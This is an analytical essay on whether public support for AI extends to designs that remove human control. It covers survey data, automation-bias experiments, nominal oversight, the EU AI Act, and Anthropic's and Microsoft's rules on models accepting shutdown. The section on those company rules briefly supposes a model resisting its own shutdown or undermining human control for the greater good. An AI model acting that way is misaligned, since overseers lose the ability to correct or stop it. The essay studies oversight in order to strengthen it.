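China had the most support for algorithms in parliament of the 11 countries in the 2021 survey, and 49% of its respondents preferred AI to a human for decisions on their welfare payments, compared with 30% of Europeans and 30% of Americans. Dreksler and colleagues also say that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Western countries. But Chinese citizens don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections, so they would lose less direct control than Europeans would if algorithms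 took parliamentary seats. Lundgren and Tallberg found that countries also differ in how much people value safety over innovation. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't necessarily mean indifference to control. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, people in Africa and the Middle East tended to combine moderate trust in AI with a strong desire for human oversight.

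Familiarity with AI seems to make people like it more without making them want less oversight. Heavy users tend to view AI more favorably, but most of those in the Annenberg survey also wanted more regulation. In the Global Dialogues, people who used AI more were also more afraid of its effect on jobs. Similarly, Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks.

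### Would they give up the off switch?

None of these polls included a question about whether people would accept an AI system that nobody could switch off. Someone who wants fully automatic job matching accepts that no official will supervise individual cases, but may still assume that the employment agency could shut the system down if it started sending people to unsuitable jobs.

Another question in the 2024 survey suggests that many such people still want a higher level of control, in which citizens approve a system before it runs without supervision. IE University found that 86.5% of respondents thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for the six public services. Since 24.5% favoured fully automatic job matching, the people who gave both answers made up at least 11% of respondents and 45% of those who favoured full automation. The true share is probably higher.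 Approval doesn't include the power to withdraw a system later, though people who insist on approval would presumably expect that power too.

The American polls hint at the same combination. If the 41% of young adults who favour AI in policymaking came from the same population as the young voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of whom wanted an off switch, at least 15% would hold both views. The two polls had different samples and dates, so this only illustrates that the answers are compatible. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in the UK and Japan also accept members of parliament using AI as a tool but resist handing it democratic decisions.

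To separate people who accept a loss of control from people who assume that someone could step in, a pollster would have to state whether anyone could. For example, respondents could read: "An AI system would hold one in ten seats in parliament. Voters, parliament, the courts and the company that built it would have no way to correct it, remove it or switch it off. Would you be for or against this?" A second group would read that parliament could correct the system, remove it or switch it off by a majority vote. People who would be in favour only in the second case make their support conditional on human control. Those who would also be in favour in the first case are exceptions to the claim that public optimism about AI assumes humans stay in control.

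The pollster should also vary who can turn the AI off. A woman who wants AI in parliament because she thinks ministers are corrupt may not want those ministers to be able to turn it off, especially when it finds corruption. Her support could rise if ministers lost the power to intervene, but collapse if voters and courts lost it too. If the question mentioned only ministers, she would look like someone who doesn't care about human control, even though she cares a great deal about which humans have it.

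Finally, some people may object to anyone, human or machine, holding power that nobody can take back. Two more groups could therefore read about giving the same seats to independent human experts, with one group told that parliament could remove them and the other told that it could not. Suppose support for the AI system fell from 50% to 20% when nobody could remove it, and support for the experts fell from 55% to 25%. Both would have lost 30 points, so the objection would not be specific to AI. If support for the experts fell only to 45%, 20 of the 30 points lost by the AI system would reflect a specific dislike of being unable to remove a machine.

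## Checking whether the oversight offered gives real control

The surveys on autonomy showed that most people want a person and an AI system to share decisions, so promising human oversight is an obvious way to win their support. The promise could mean that an official can shut the system down, or that a clerk clicks "approve" several hundred times a day. People who support AI because they expect human control may get much less of it than they had in mind.

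### A little control goes a long way

People will use an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they can change its results, even slightly. In three experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants and a statistical model used the same nine pieces of information about each student. Participants knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bigger bonus for better predictions.

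In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory each made predictions for 20 students. Three of the four groups first had to choose between relying on the model and relying only on themselves. In the group that couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% in the group that could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% in the group that could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. The fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked.

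The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control was necessary:

| What people could do to the model's predictions | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The differences between the last three groups could easily be due to chance, so cutting people's power by 80% had no detectable effect on their choice. Yet the power to move a prediction by two percentiles is of little use. Someone who moved every prediction in the right direction could reduce the model's usual error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5 at best, and both errors would earn the same 20-cent bonus under the payment rules.

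The third experiment, with 818 people, suggests that having some control can make people more willing to give it up. In a first round of 10 predictions, some people had to accept the model's predictions and others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Everyone then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the predictions, 30% now left them entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had had to accept them. However, the people who had to accept the model's predictions had made none of their own, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs would have been.

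Accepting a small amount of control was sensible in this task because the model predicted better than most people. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 24.5 for those who relied only on their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore recommend that managers who want their staff to use algorithms let them make limited adjustments. In a related study, people were also more willing to use another person's predictions if they could adjust them.

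Limited control is a bigger problem when the control is meant to stop a system that has gone wrong. If citizens react as these participants did, they could support a government system nearly as much when the official overseeing it has only token power as when the official can shut it down. This is an extrapolation, because the participants held the power themselves and little was at stake. But they also knew exactly how small their power was, since they had to type out a description of it before they began, while a citizen who hears that "a human oversees the system" knows much less about how much control that human has.

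### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

*Nominal oversight* is human oversight that exists on paper but rarely changes what the system does. It is hard to recognise from how often reviewers overturn decisions. A reviewer who overturns 1% of decisions may be catching every mistake made by a system that is wrong 1% of the time, or a tenth of the mistakes made by a system that is wrong 10% of the time. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers accept.

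People often accept an AI system's recommendations because of *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after statistical adjustment. If the errors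 affected only those three cases, the drop in them was about 28 points. The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than many reviewers get.

Expertise helps people catch AI mistakes, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones 19.8%. Otherwise, both groups got about 80% right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so their training may not explain the lower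 rate.

Many organisations let AI handle the easy cases and send people the ones where its confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items, of which the AI had got 76 wrong. When participants saw the AI's suggestions, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the items it had got right. On the items it had got wrong, where people were needed to correct it, the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, and participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

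People who support AI because they expect humans to catch its mistakes may be less likely than sceptics to catch those mistakes themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

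These error rates don't measure how often reviewers fail at work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or has no data. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that failed so often. Reviewers at work may do better because their mistakes have real consequences, or worse because people find it hard to stay alert for errors they almost never see.

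### Too little time, information or authority

Some reviewers fail because their job makes success nearly impossible. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as mixed and says the effect may depend on the task. More time may not help much if the reviewer has nothing to check the system's answer against.

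Reviewers who see only the system's output can't easily verify it independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Adding an explanation doesn't consistently help, and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Reviewers also can't correct decisions that never reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on the reviewers' competence and partly on which outputs the system sends them.

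Even a reviewer who knows about a problem may not act on it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional judged 12 pairs of applicants, choosing one from each pair for a job or loan. One group had no AI, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its AI's advice as often as the second group did.

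Automation bias may not be the whole explanation. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI was somewhat better at predicting performance (about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one). Some may have noticed the discrimination but followed the AI's advice to earn more. Participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank employee with the formal power to reject a profitable recommendation still has good reason to accept it if she would have to explain the rejection to her manager.

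### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Failed oversight may cause harm beyond the errors it leaves uncorrected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines 41 policies and argues that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the employee who approved the decision.

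One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk scores when sentencing defendants. The court required written warnings about the scores' limitations and said that a score must not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion thus helped justify using the algorithm. But if judges give the scores too much weight despite the warnings, that discretion offers defendants little protection.

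The evidence for Green's first flaw, that reviewers miss errors, is stronger than the evidence for the second, that oversight policies legitimise bad systems. Experiments can show the first, but showing the second would require knowing what governments would have done without the policies. Some would probably have adopted the same algorithms with no human check at all. The second claim is still plausible, because participants in the forecasting experiments accepted an imperfect model much more often when they were given a tiny amount of control over it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, also calls the logic behind human review "intuitive and politically reassuring".

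Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then review the plan. This would prevent agencies from treating the mere presence of a reviewer as a safeguard. It would also delay some useful systems, including some that make fewer mistakes than the officials they assist.

### What European law requires

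The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

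- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas could lead to someone being detained.

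Article 14 covers most of the problems in the experiments, but it sets no minimum time per case, no maximum workload and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers who know about automation bias can also still show it, as the trial with trained doctors found. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that organisations using these systems must also give overseers training, authority and proper support. A court could reasonably decide that an overworked reviewer doesn't meet the requirement for effective oversight, but the text leaves that judgement open.

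None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and procedures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

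### When oversight can work

One could reply to Green that these failures call for better oversight. They suggest that reviewers need competence, independent information to check the AI's answers against, enough time to use that information, and the authority to refuse a recommendation without damaging their careers. To control the system as a whole, someone must also be able to stop it.

Reviewers can do well when they have evidence to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases in which a creditor may win because the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant gave citations that helped reviewers check its answers against the case documents. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and took over 25% less time on each legal requirement. On one requirement, the balance of the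 debt, they made 62% fewer errors. Helping a person review a case is a different task from checking a system that has already decided, but the study shows that speed and accuracy don't always conflict.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real medical practice, also offers some encouraging evidence. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, and they take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the similarity doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

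Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation can make them more independent. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which this reduced over-reliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require them to decide first. A company that tests only whether users like its oversight could therefore choose a less effective version.

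An organisation could use the researchers' method to check its own oversight. It could slip a few cases with known errors into the reviewers' work, record how many they catch, and make sure those cases affect no one. If the reviewers caught few of the errors, the organisation would know its oversight was nominal. It could then give the reviewers more time or better information and test them again.

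### A hypothetical benefits office

Suppose an AI system decides 500 benefit claims a day and an official must approve each decision. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take her 15,000 seconds, or 4 hours and 10 minutes. This fits into a working day, and the office can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. But there is a lot that she can't check:

| What she could check in 30 seconds | What she couldn't check |
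|---|---|
| Whether the name on the letter matches the claim | Whether bank statements support the income that the AI recorded |
| Whether the stated reason fits the decision | Whether the applicant can explain a missing document |
| Whether an amount is obviously absurd | Whether the AI refuses one group of people unfairly often |

Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, or 10 a day. Four of these errors are visible on the official's screen, and the other six only in the original documents. If she spots half of the errors on her screen, she corrects two a day and approves eight.

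A thorough check might take 10 minutes. Checking all 500 claims this way would take 83 hours and 20 minutes, so the office would need at least 10 more officials. Alternatively, the official could use her 4 hours and 10 minutes to check 25 randomly chosen claims thoroughly. She would then find about one error every two days, so she would correct fewer everyday mistakes than before.

But she would be much more useful in a major failure. Suppose a faulty software update made the AI wrongly refuse 100 of the 500 claims, for reasons visible only in the documents. A random sample of 25 claims would contain about five of these refusals on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. If she had the authority to stop the system, she could do so the same day. If she instead had 30 seconds for each claim, she might approve all 100 wrong refusals.

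If a pollster asked people to choose between an office where a person reviews every decision and one where a person reviews one decision in 20, most would probably choose the first. In this example, people in that office would correct more ordinary mistakes but be much less likely to notice when the whole system failed.

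## Judging whether an autonomous design has public consent

Suppose the benefits office cited that majority as proof that the public had consented to its AI system. The people polled would have agreed to a person reviewing every decision, but few would have guessed that the reviewer had 30 seconds for each. Companies and governments face the same problem on a larger scale when they use public support for AI to justify letting AI systems act on their own authority.

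### Four ways to hand over authority

An *autonomy-granting design* is a product, rule or training choice that lets an AI system act on its own authority where a person decided before. Here are four examples:

| Design | What the AI system now decides | Who could take the decision back | Who suffers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that books, buys and sends messages without asking | Each step of a task | The user | The user and the people it deals with |
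| AI systems that lead AI research | Which experiments to run and how to train the next model | The company's managers | Possibly everyone |
| Government decisions that take effect without an official's approval | Who gets a benefit, a permit or a fine | The agency, the courts or parliament | The people the decisions are about |
| A model that may follow its own judgment against instructions | Whether to do what a user or company asks | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model | The user and anyone else the request concerns |

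None of these designs necessarily causes a loss of control, but they differ in who can opt out. A user who dislikes her agent can delete it, but someone who objects to AI systems designing their own successors has to live with the result even if she never uses the company's products.

In the last case, it matters whether the model refuses a request or resists human control. A model that declines to write a threatening letter has overruled its user, but she can still write the letter herself, and the developer can still retrain the model or shut it down. A model that prevented its own shutdown because it judged it a mistake would take control away from everyone.

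### What Anthropic and Microsoft ask of their models

Two AI companies have published rules that deal with both refusal and resistance. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, plays a crucial role in their training, and is the "final authority" on the company's vision. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, written for the company's own MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

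Microsoft and Anthropic both want their models to let people stop them. Hennis (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that they also may not hide their reasoning. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, asks Claude not to actively undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for instance when they tell it to stop an action. Anthropic wants Claude to give this priority over being ethical in general.

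Both companies want their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic writes that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience", even to Anthropic itself, and Claude may refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong. A Microsoft model must fail a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. The main difference is that Claude may rely on its own ethical judgment, while Microsoft's models are supposed to rely on the code, although they also need some judgment to decide whether a request violates it.

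Some people think Anthropic's approach is riskier. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that many acquaintances preferred what the commenter described as OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders. The acquaintances worried that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should undermine human control for the greater good. A model that only follows instructions would have less reason to do that, but it would protect less against a person who gives it terrible instructions.

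The companies differ more on how autonomy might grow. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. In the January text, it treats granting them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much bigger step, which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. Microsoft's draft requires an agreed stopping condition for autonomous work, and a model needs new authorisation to continue past it. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman rejected the goal of an unlimited entity "with high degrees of autonomy". Still, requiring new authorisation doesn't stop customers from approving longer and longer tasks.

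Suppose someone supports Claude because people can stop it. The current rule should reassure her. But Anthropic bases the rule on the current period of AI development, which Fortune (2026) calls a "critical development phase", and Anthropic will have a large say in when that period ends. The company can't infer from her support today whether she would accept an AI system with more authority later.

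The rules are also weaker than they may sound to the public. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always behave as intended, and the constitution does not fully fit some of its specialised models. Microsoft is not yet using its draft code in training, and plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Hennis points out that the code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so a customer can't assume it applies to every AI feature in a Microsoft product.

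Microsoft's draft gives control to the company and its customers. It ranks the code first, the policies of organisations that build products on the models second, and users' preferences third. People who are affected by a model but don't use it have no place in this ranking. The consultation let them comment, but the people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample. The draft also kept the ability to shut models down, so even an enthusiastic response would not be consent to removing that ability.

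### When people regard power as rightful

A use of power has *perceived legitimacy* if citizens regard it as rightful, which surveys can measure. It has *normative legitimacy* if it actually is rightful, which takes argument as well as data to establish. Either can exist without the other. For example, most citizens might approve of a court that convicts innocent members of an unpopular minority and resent one that acquits them.

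Perceived legitimacy can also rest on a false belief. Residents of a town may trust its AI system because they think the mayor can overrule it. If she can't, a survey will still correctly show that they consider the system legitimate, but their approval is poor evidence that the system is legitimate. Oversight that exists only in name could easily create this kind of approval.

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which depends on whether decisions respond to what citizens want, from *output legitimacy*, which depends on whether the decisions have good results for them. Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on whether the decision-making process is fair, open and accountable. An AI system that allocates hospital beds could have high output legitimacy because it saves lives, but little input legitimacy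 if citizens had no say in its priorities, and little throughput legitimacy if nobody could find out why it turned a patient away.

The philosopher John Danaher made an influential argument about this in 2016. He used the word *algocracy* for rule by algorithm and argued roughly as follows:

1. To be legitimate, a procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
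2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves are good.

Danaher compared this with rule by experts, who may know best but whose claim to authority other people can't properly assess. He considered both resisting algorithmic systems and accommodating them, for example through human review, and doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

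The strength of Danaher's argument depends a lot on how much understanding its first premise requires. Hardly any citizens can follow the statistics used to approve a new medicine, yet few people consider medicines regulators illegitimate. Independent scientists can check a regulator's work, though, and parliament can replace its leaders. If outsiders could check an AI system in the same way, the part of Danaher's argument about understanding would be much weaker. The part about participation would keep its force, because experts can fully understand a decision in which citizens had no say.

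### Experiments on legitimacy

In a German experiment, people noticed a loss of participation when AI was involved but saw nothing else wrong with involving it. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, surveyed 1,205 people in July and August 2022. Some read that a citizens' council would propose sites for wind turbines. The others read that an AI system would propose them, using data that included local acceptance of turbines. In both versions, officials at the regional authority had to approve the sites.

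| Type of legitimacy, rated from 1 to 5 | Citizens' council proposes | AI proposes | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me could influence the process | 3.01 | 2.78 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Throughput: the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 3.14 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.09 to 0.11) |
| Output: the process would achieve its goals | 3.46 | 3.46 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |
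| Output: I accept and agree with the decision | 3.38 | 3.32 | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |

The confidence intervals in the last three rows are narrow, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large difference. The comparison also didn't change when people were told that energy had become a matter of national security, as many German politicians were arguing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The lower input rating may have little to do with AI. Lünich and colleagues stress that a citizens' council gives people an unusually visible way to take part, and that the gap might be smaller if the alternative were an ordinary planning office. The result does suggest that having one's opinions measured is not the same as having a say, because people felt they had less influence even though the AI system took local opinion into account. A company that used survey data to decide how much autonomy the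 public would tolerate might get a similar reaction.

Since officials had the final word in both versions, the experiment doesn't show how people would judge an AI system that chose the sites by itself. An experiment in China has the same limitation. Its 978 participants, who had a basic understanding of AI, imagined that an AI system had calculated their welfare payment and an official had confirmed it. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the officials who used it) and who held them to account (political leaders, experts or ordinary citizens).

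People found the arrangement most legitimate when officials had to answer for mistakes and least legitimate when the AI system did. They also preferred that citizens, rather than political leaders or experts, demand those answers. These effects were small, the largest being about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. But nothing had gone wrong in the story, and people might care much more about who is responsible after an actual mistake. The low rating for experts may be specific to China. The researchers suggest that people there may see experts as close to the government.

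Similarly, *AI in the Public Eye* reports that 932 Finnish civil servants considered automated assessments of families' needs in child welfare considerably more legitimate when the authorities disclosed the algorithm and when a person was involved.

### Why support for AI may not cover a loss of control

When people support something on the assumption that it has a certain feature, their support doesn't authorise a version without that feature. A woman who gives her son a power of attorney that she can revoke has not agreed to one that she can't. The corresponding argument about AI is:

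1. Support for AI authorises a particular design only if it extends to the features of that design that matter most to the supporters.
2. Whether people can correct or stop an AI system matters this much to many of its supporters.
3. When they expressed their support, nobody told them that the design would remove this control.
4. So their support does not authorise the design.

The second premise is empirical. The UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail supports it, since far more people wanted less AI after reading that the government could no longer manage without it. The hiring experiment also supports it. However, the British permit experiment and the minority who accept full automation suggest that it doesn't hold for everyone or for every task.

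Someone who pictured nothing when she told a pollster that she supports AI has not agreed to lose control of it, so the argument doesn't require an estimate of how many people picture human control by default. Whether she assumed human control matters more for predicting how she will react when she learns that a design is autonomous.

The conclusion is also fairly modest. A developer or government can't use general support for AI to justify removing human control, but there could be other justifications. There are several good objections to the argument, and most of them involve such a justification.

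### Objections and replies

People rarely know the technical details of what they support. Voters back new railways, for example, without knowing how the signals work. If not knowing a detail cancelled their support, no government could claim public backing for anything complicated.

This is a good reason not to demand knowledge of every detail. But a detail matters for consent if learning it would change many people's answers. For example, many people would turn against a railway if they learned that its trains couldn't brake. The three-version experiment can show whether human control is such a detail. If support falls sharply without human control, a government can't leave out the question of control when it claims that people support the design.

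**Citizens elect representatives to decide for them.** A parliament can lawfully introduce a system that most voters dislike or have never heard of. I think this is the most important limit on the argument, because a design that gives AI autonomy can have democratic authority without being popular.

If elected representatives approve an autonomous design, its justification is the law, and the government should cite that law instead of a poll. Representatives must also know what power they are handing over, and they hold their own power only until the next election. John Locke argued in the 17th century that a legislature can't transfer its lawmaking power to others, because the people only delegated it. A parliament that lets an AI system set fines can reverse that decision the next year. If it makes the system impossible to remove, it also decides for every later parliament and the voters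 who elect it.

**Good results may justify delegation.** Many countries let central banks set interest rates without asking voters or ministers, largely because this seems to keep inflation lower. If an AI system made better decisions than officials, people might be foolish to insist on human control.

Central banks combine autonomy with control, since a legislature can change a bank's mandate or replace its leaders. Good results can justify delegation as long as someone can tell whether they are still good and end the arrangement if they aren't. If a design removes that ability, people have to trust all its future results based on its past ones.

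Private products don't seem to need public consent as long as the customer bears most of the risk and knows what she is buying. Under those conditions, a customer who wants an agent to manage her calendar without asking should be free to buy one. The argument is much less convincing when a company lets AI systems lead the development of more powerful ones, because its customers can't consent on behalf of everyone else who might be harmed.

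A majority may reject a safe system that would save lives, or accept one that treats a minority badly. For example, a city where most people have never claimed benefits could vote to abolish claimants' right to appeal. Public consent is therefore neither always necessary nor enough to make a design legitimate. This objection weakens the case of developers who cite favourable polls as much as that of campaigners who cite unfavourable ones. It also gives people a reason to keep control, since a majority can correct its mistake only if the decision is reversible.

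### Choices that nobody can undo

An invented example shows how much reversibility can be worth. A city can run its water supply with an AI system that engineers are able to overrule, or with one that nobody can. If the AI is sound, the first arrangement is worth 10 units to the city and the second is worth 12, because no engineer ever slows it down. If the AI has a serious flaw, the first costs 5 units before the engineers switch it off and the second costs 100. Let q be the probability that the AI is sound. The second arrangement has the higher expected value only if

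12q − 100(1 − q) > 10q − 5(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 95/97, or about 98%. A city that was 90% sure would expect 8.5 units from the first arrangement and 0.8 from the second.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If a flaw in the second arrangement caused a loss of only 10 units, the city would need to be just 71% sure. So the argument is strong for systems that could do enormous damage and weak for low-stakes ones, such as a system that schedules rubbish collection.

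Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an AI system could find a cure for a disease, some patients will die while the public decides. This is mainly a reason to use AI sooner, and usually not a reason to give up control of it. In the example, the city gets 10 of the possible 12 units while its engineers can still intervene. A developer who wants to remove control has to show that the other two units are worth the risk.

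### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The two conditions are separate, so the public could reject superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it was controllable. People might object for reasons other than danger, such as not wanting machines to do most of the world's thinking.

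Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy. "Strong public buy-in" is hard to apply because the statement doesn't specify whether the public means Americans or everyone in the world, what share of them would have to agree, or how anyone would find out. The choice of population matters a great deal, since people in Asia and Latin America are more positive about AI than North Americans. A ban might also create problems, because a government strong enough to enforce one would gain extensive power over computing, and a country that didn't join could go ahead alone.

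Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said in reply to a different criticism that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition, safety, better than the second, public agreement. A company can try to meet a safety requirement through better research, but that research won't secure public agreement if people don't want the product.

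A short statement can reasonably leave such details for later, but they decide the outcome. In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll, 58% of voters opposed building superintelligent AI, so it clearly lacks American public support at present. If that figure fell to 45%, supporters and opponents could both claim public support, depending on how the pollster described human control.

### Letting people think it over

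Ordinary polls ask for an opinion within seconds, often on something people have never considered. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, researchers survey a random sample of the public. They then invite the participants to spend a day or more reading balanced briefings, discussing the subject in small moderated groups, and questioning experts who disagree. Afterward, the participants answer the original questions again. A *citizens' assembly* also brings together randomly chosen people, usually for several weekends, but they agree on recommendations instead of answering a questionnaire.

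These methods partly answer the objection that people don't know enough. They can also show whether a first reaction lasts, unlike experiments in which people answer minutes after reading a frightening paragraph. But organisers choose the briefings and the experts, and may influence the result without meaning to. They could check this by randomly assigning each group a briefing written by either supporters or opponents of the design, then comparing the groups' views at the end.

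By the end, the participants also know much more than the public they came from. Their answers are good evidence of what the public would think if it had studied the matter, but they don't show that the public has actually agreed. A government should therefore treat the result as advice to voters and parliament.

### How to judge a claim of public backing

Anyone who wants to check whether the public supports an autonomy-granting design could take six steps:

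1. Name the decision or power that passes to the AI system.
2. State who can reverse this, how quickly and at what cost.
3. Ask randomly chosen groups about the design with human control stated, absent and unspecified.
4. Survey the people most affected separately.
5. Let a random sample learn about the design and discuss it before answering.
6. Ask again once the system is in use, and check that the promised control works.

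The fourth step matters because general support may not extend to the people who live with the consequences. For example, Lünich and colleagues cite German research in which 50% of people generally accepted onshore wind farms, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home.

In an invented example, a city wants an AI system to allocate its council flats. The mayor cites a poll in which 62% of residents supported "using AI to allocate council housing faster". The contract makes the system's decisions final. The city would also close its allocation office, which would take three years to rebuild. These facts about the contract and the office complete the first two steps, but the poll didn't mention them.

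The city then surveys residents and people on the waiting list, with 1,000 people from each group answering each version. It also invites 300 randomly chosen residents to a weekend of deliberation. All the numbers are invented:

| Who answered | Control unspecified | A tribunal can overturn decisions and the city can end the system | Nobody can do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 62% | 66% | 31% |
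| People on the waiting list | 58% | 71% | 17% |
| Residents after deliberation | Not asked | 74% | 24% |

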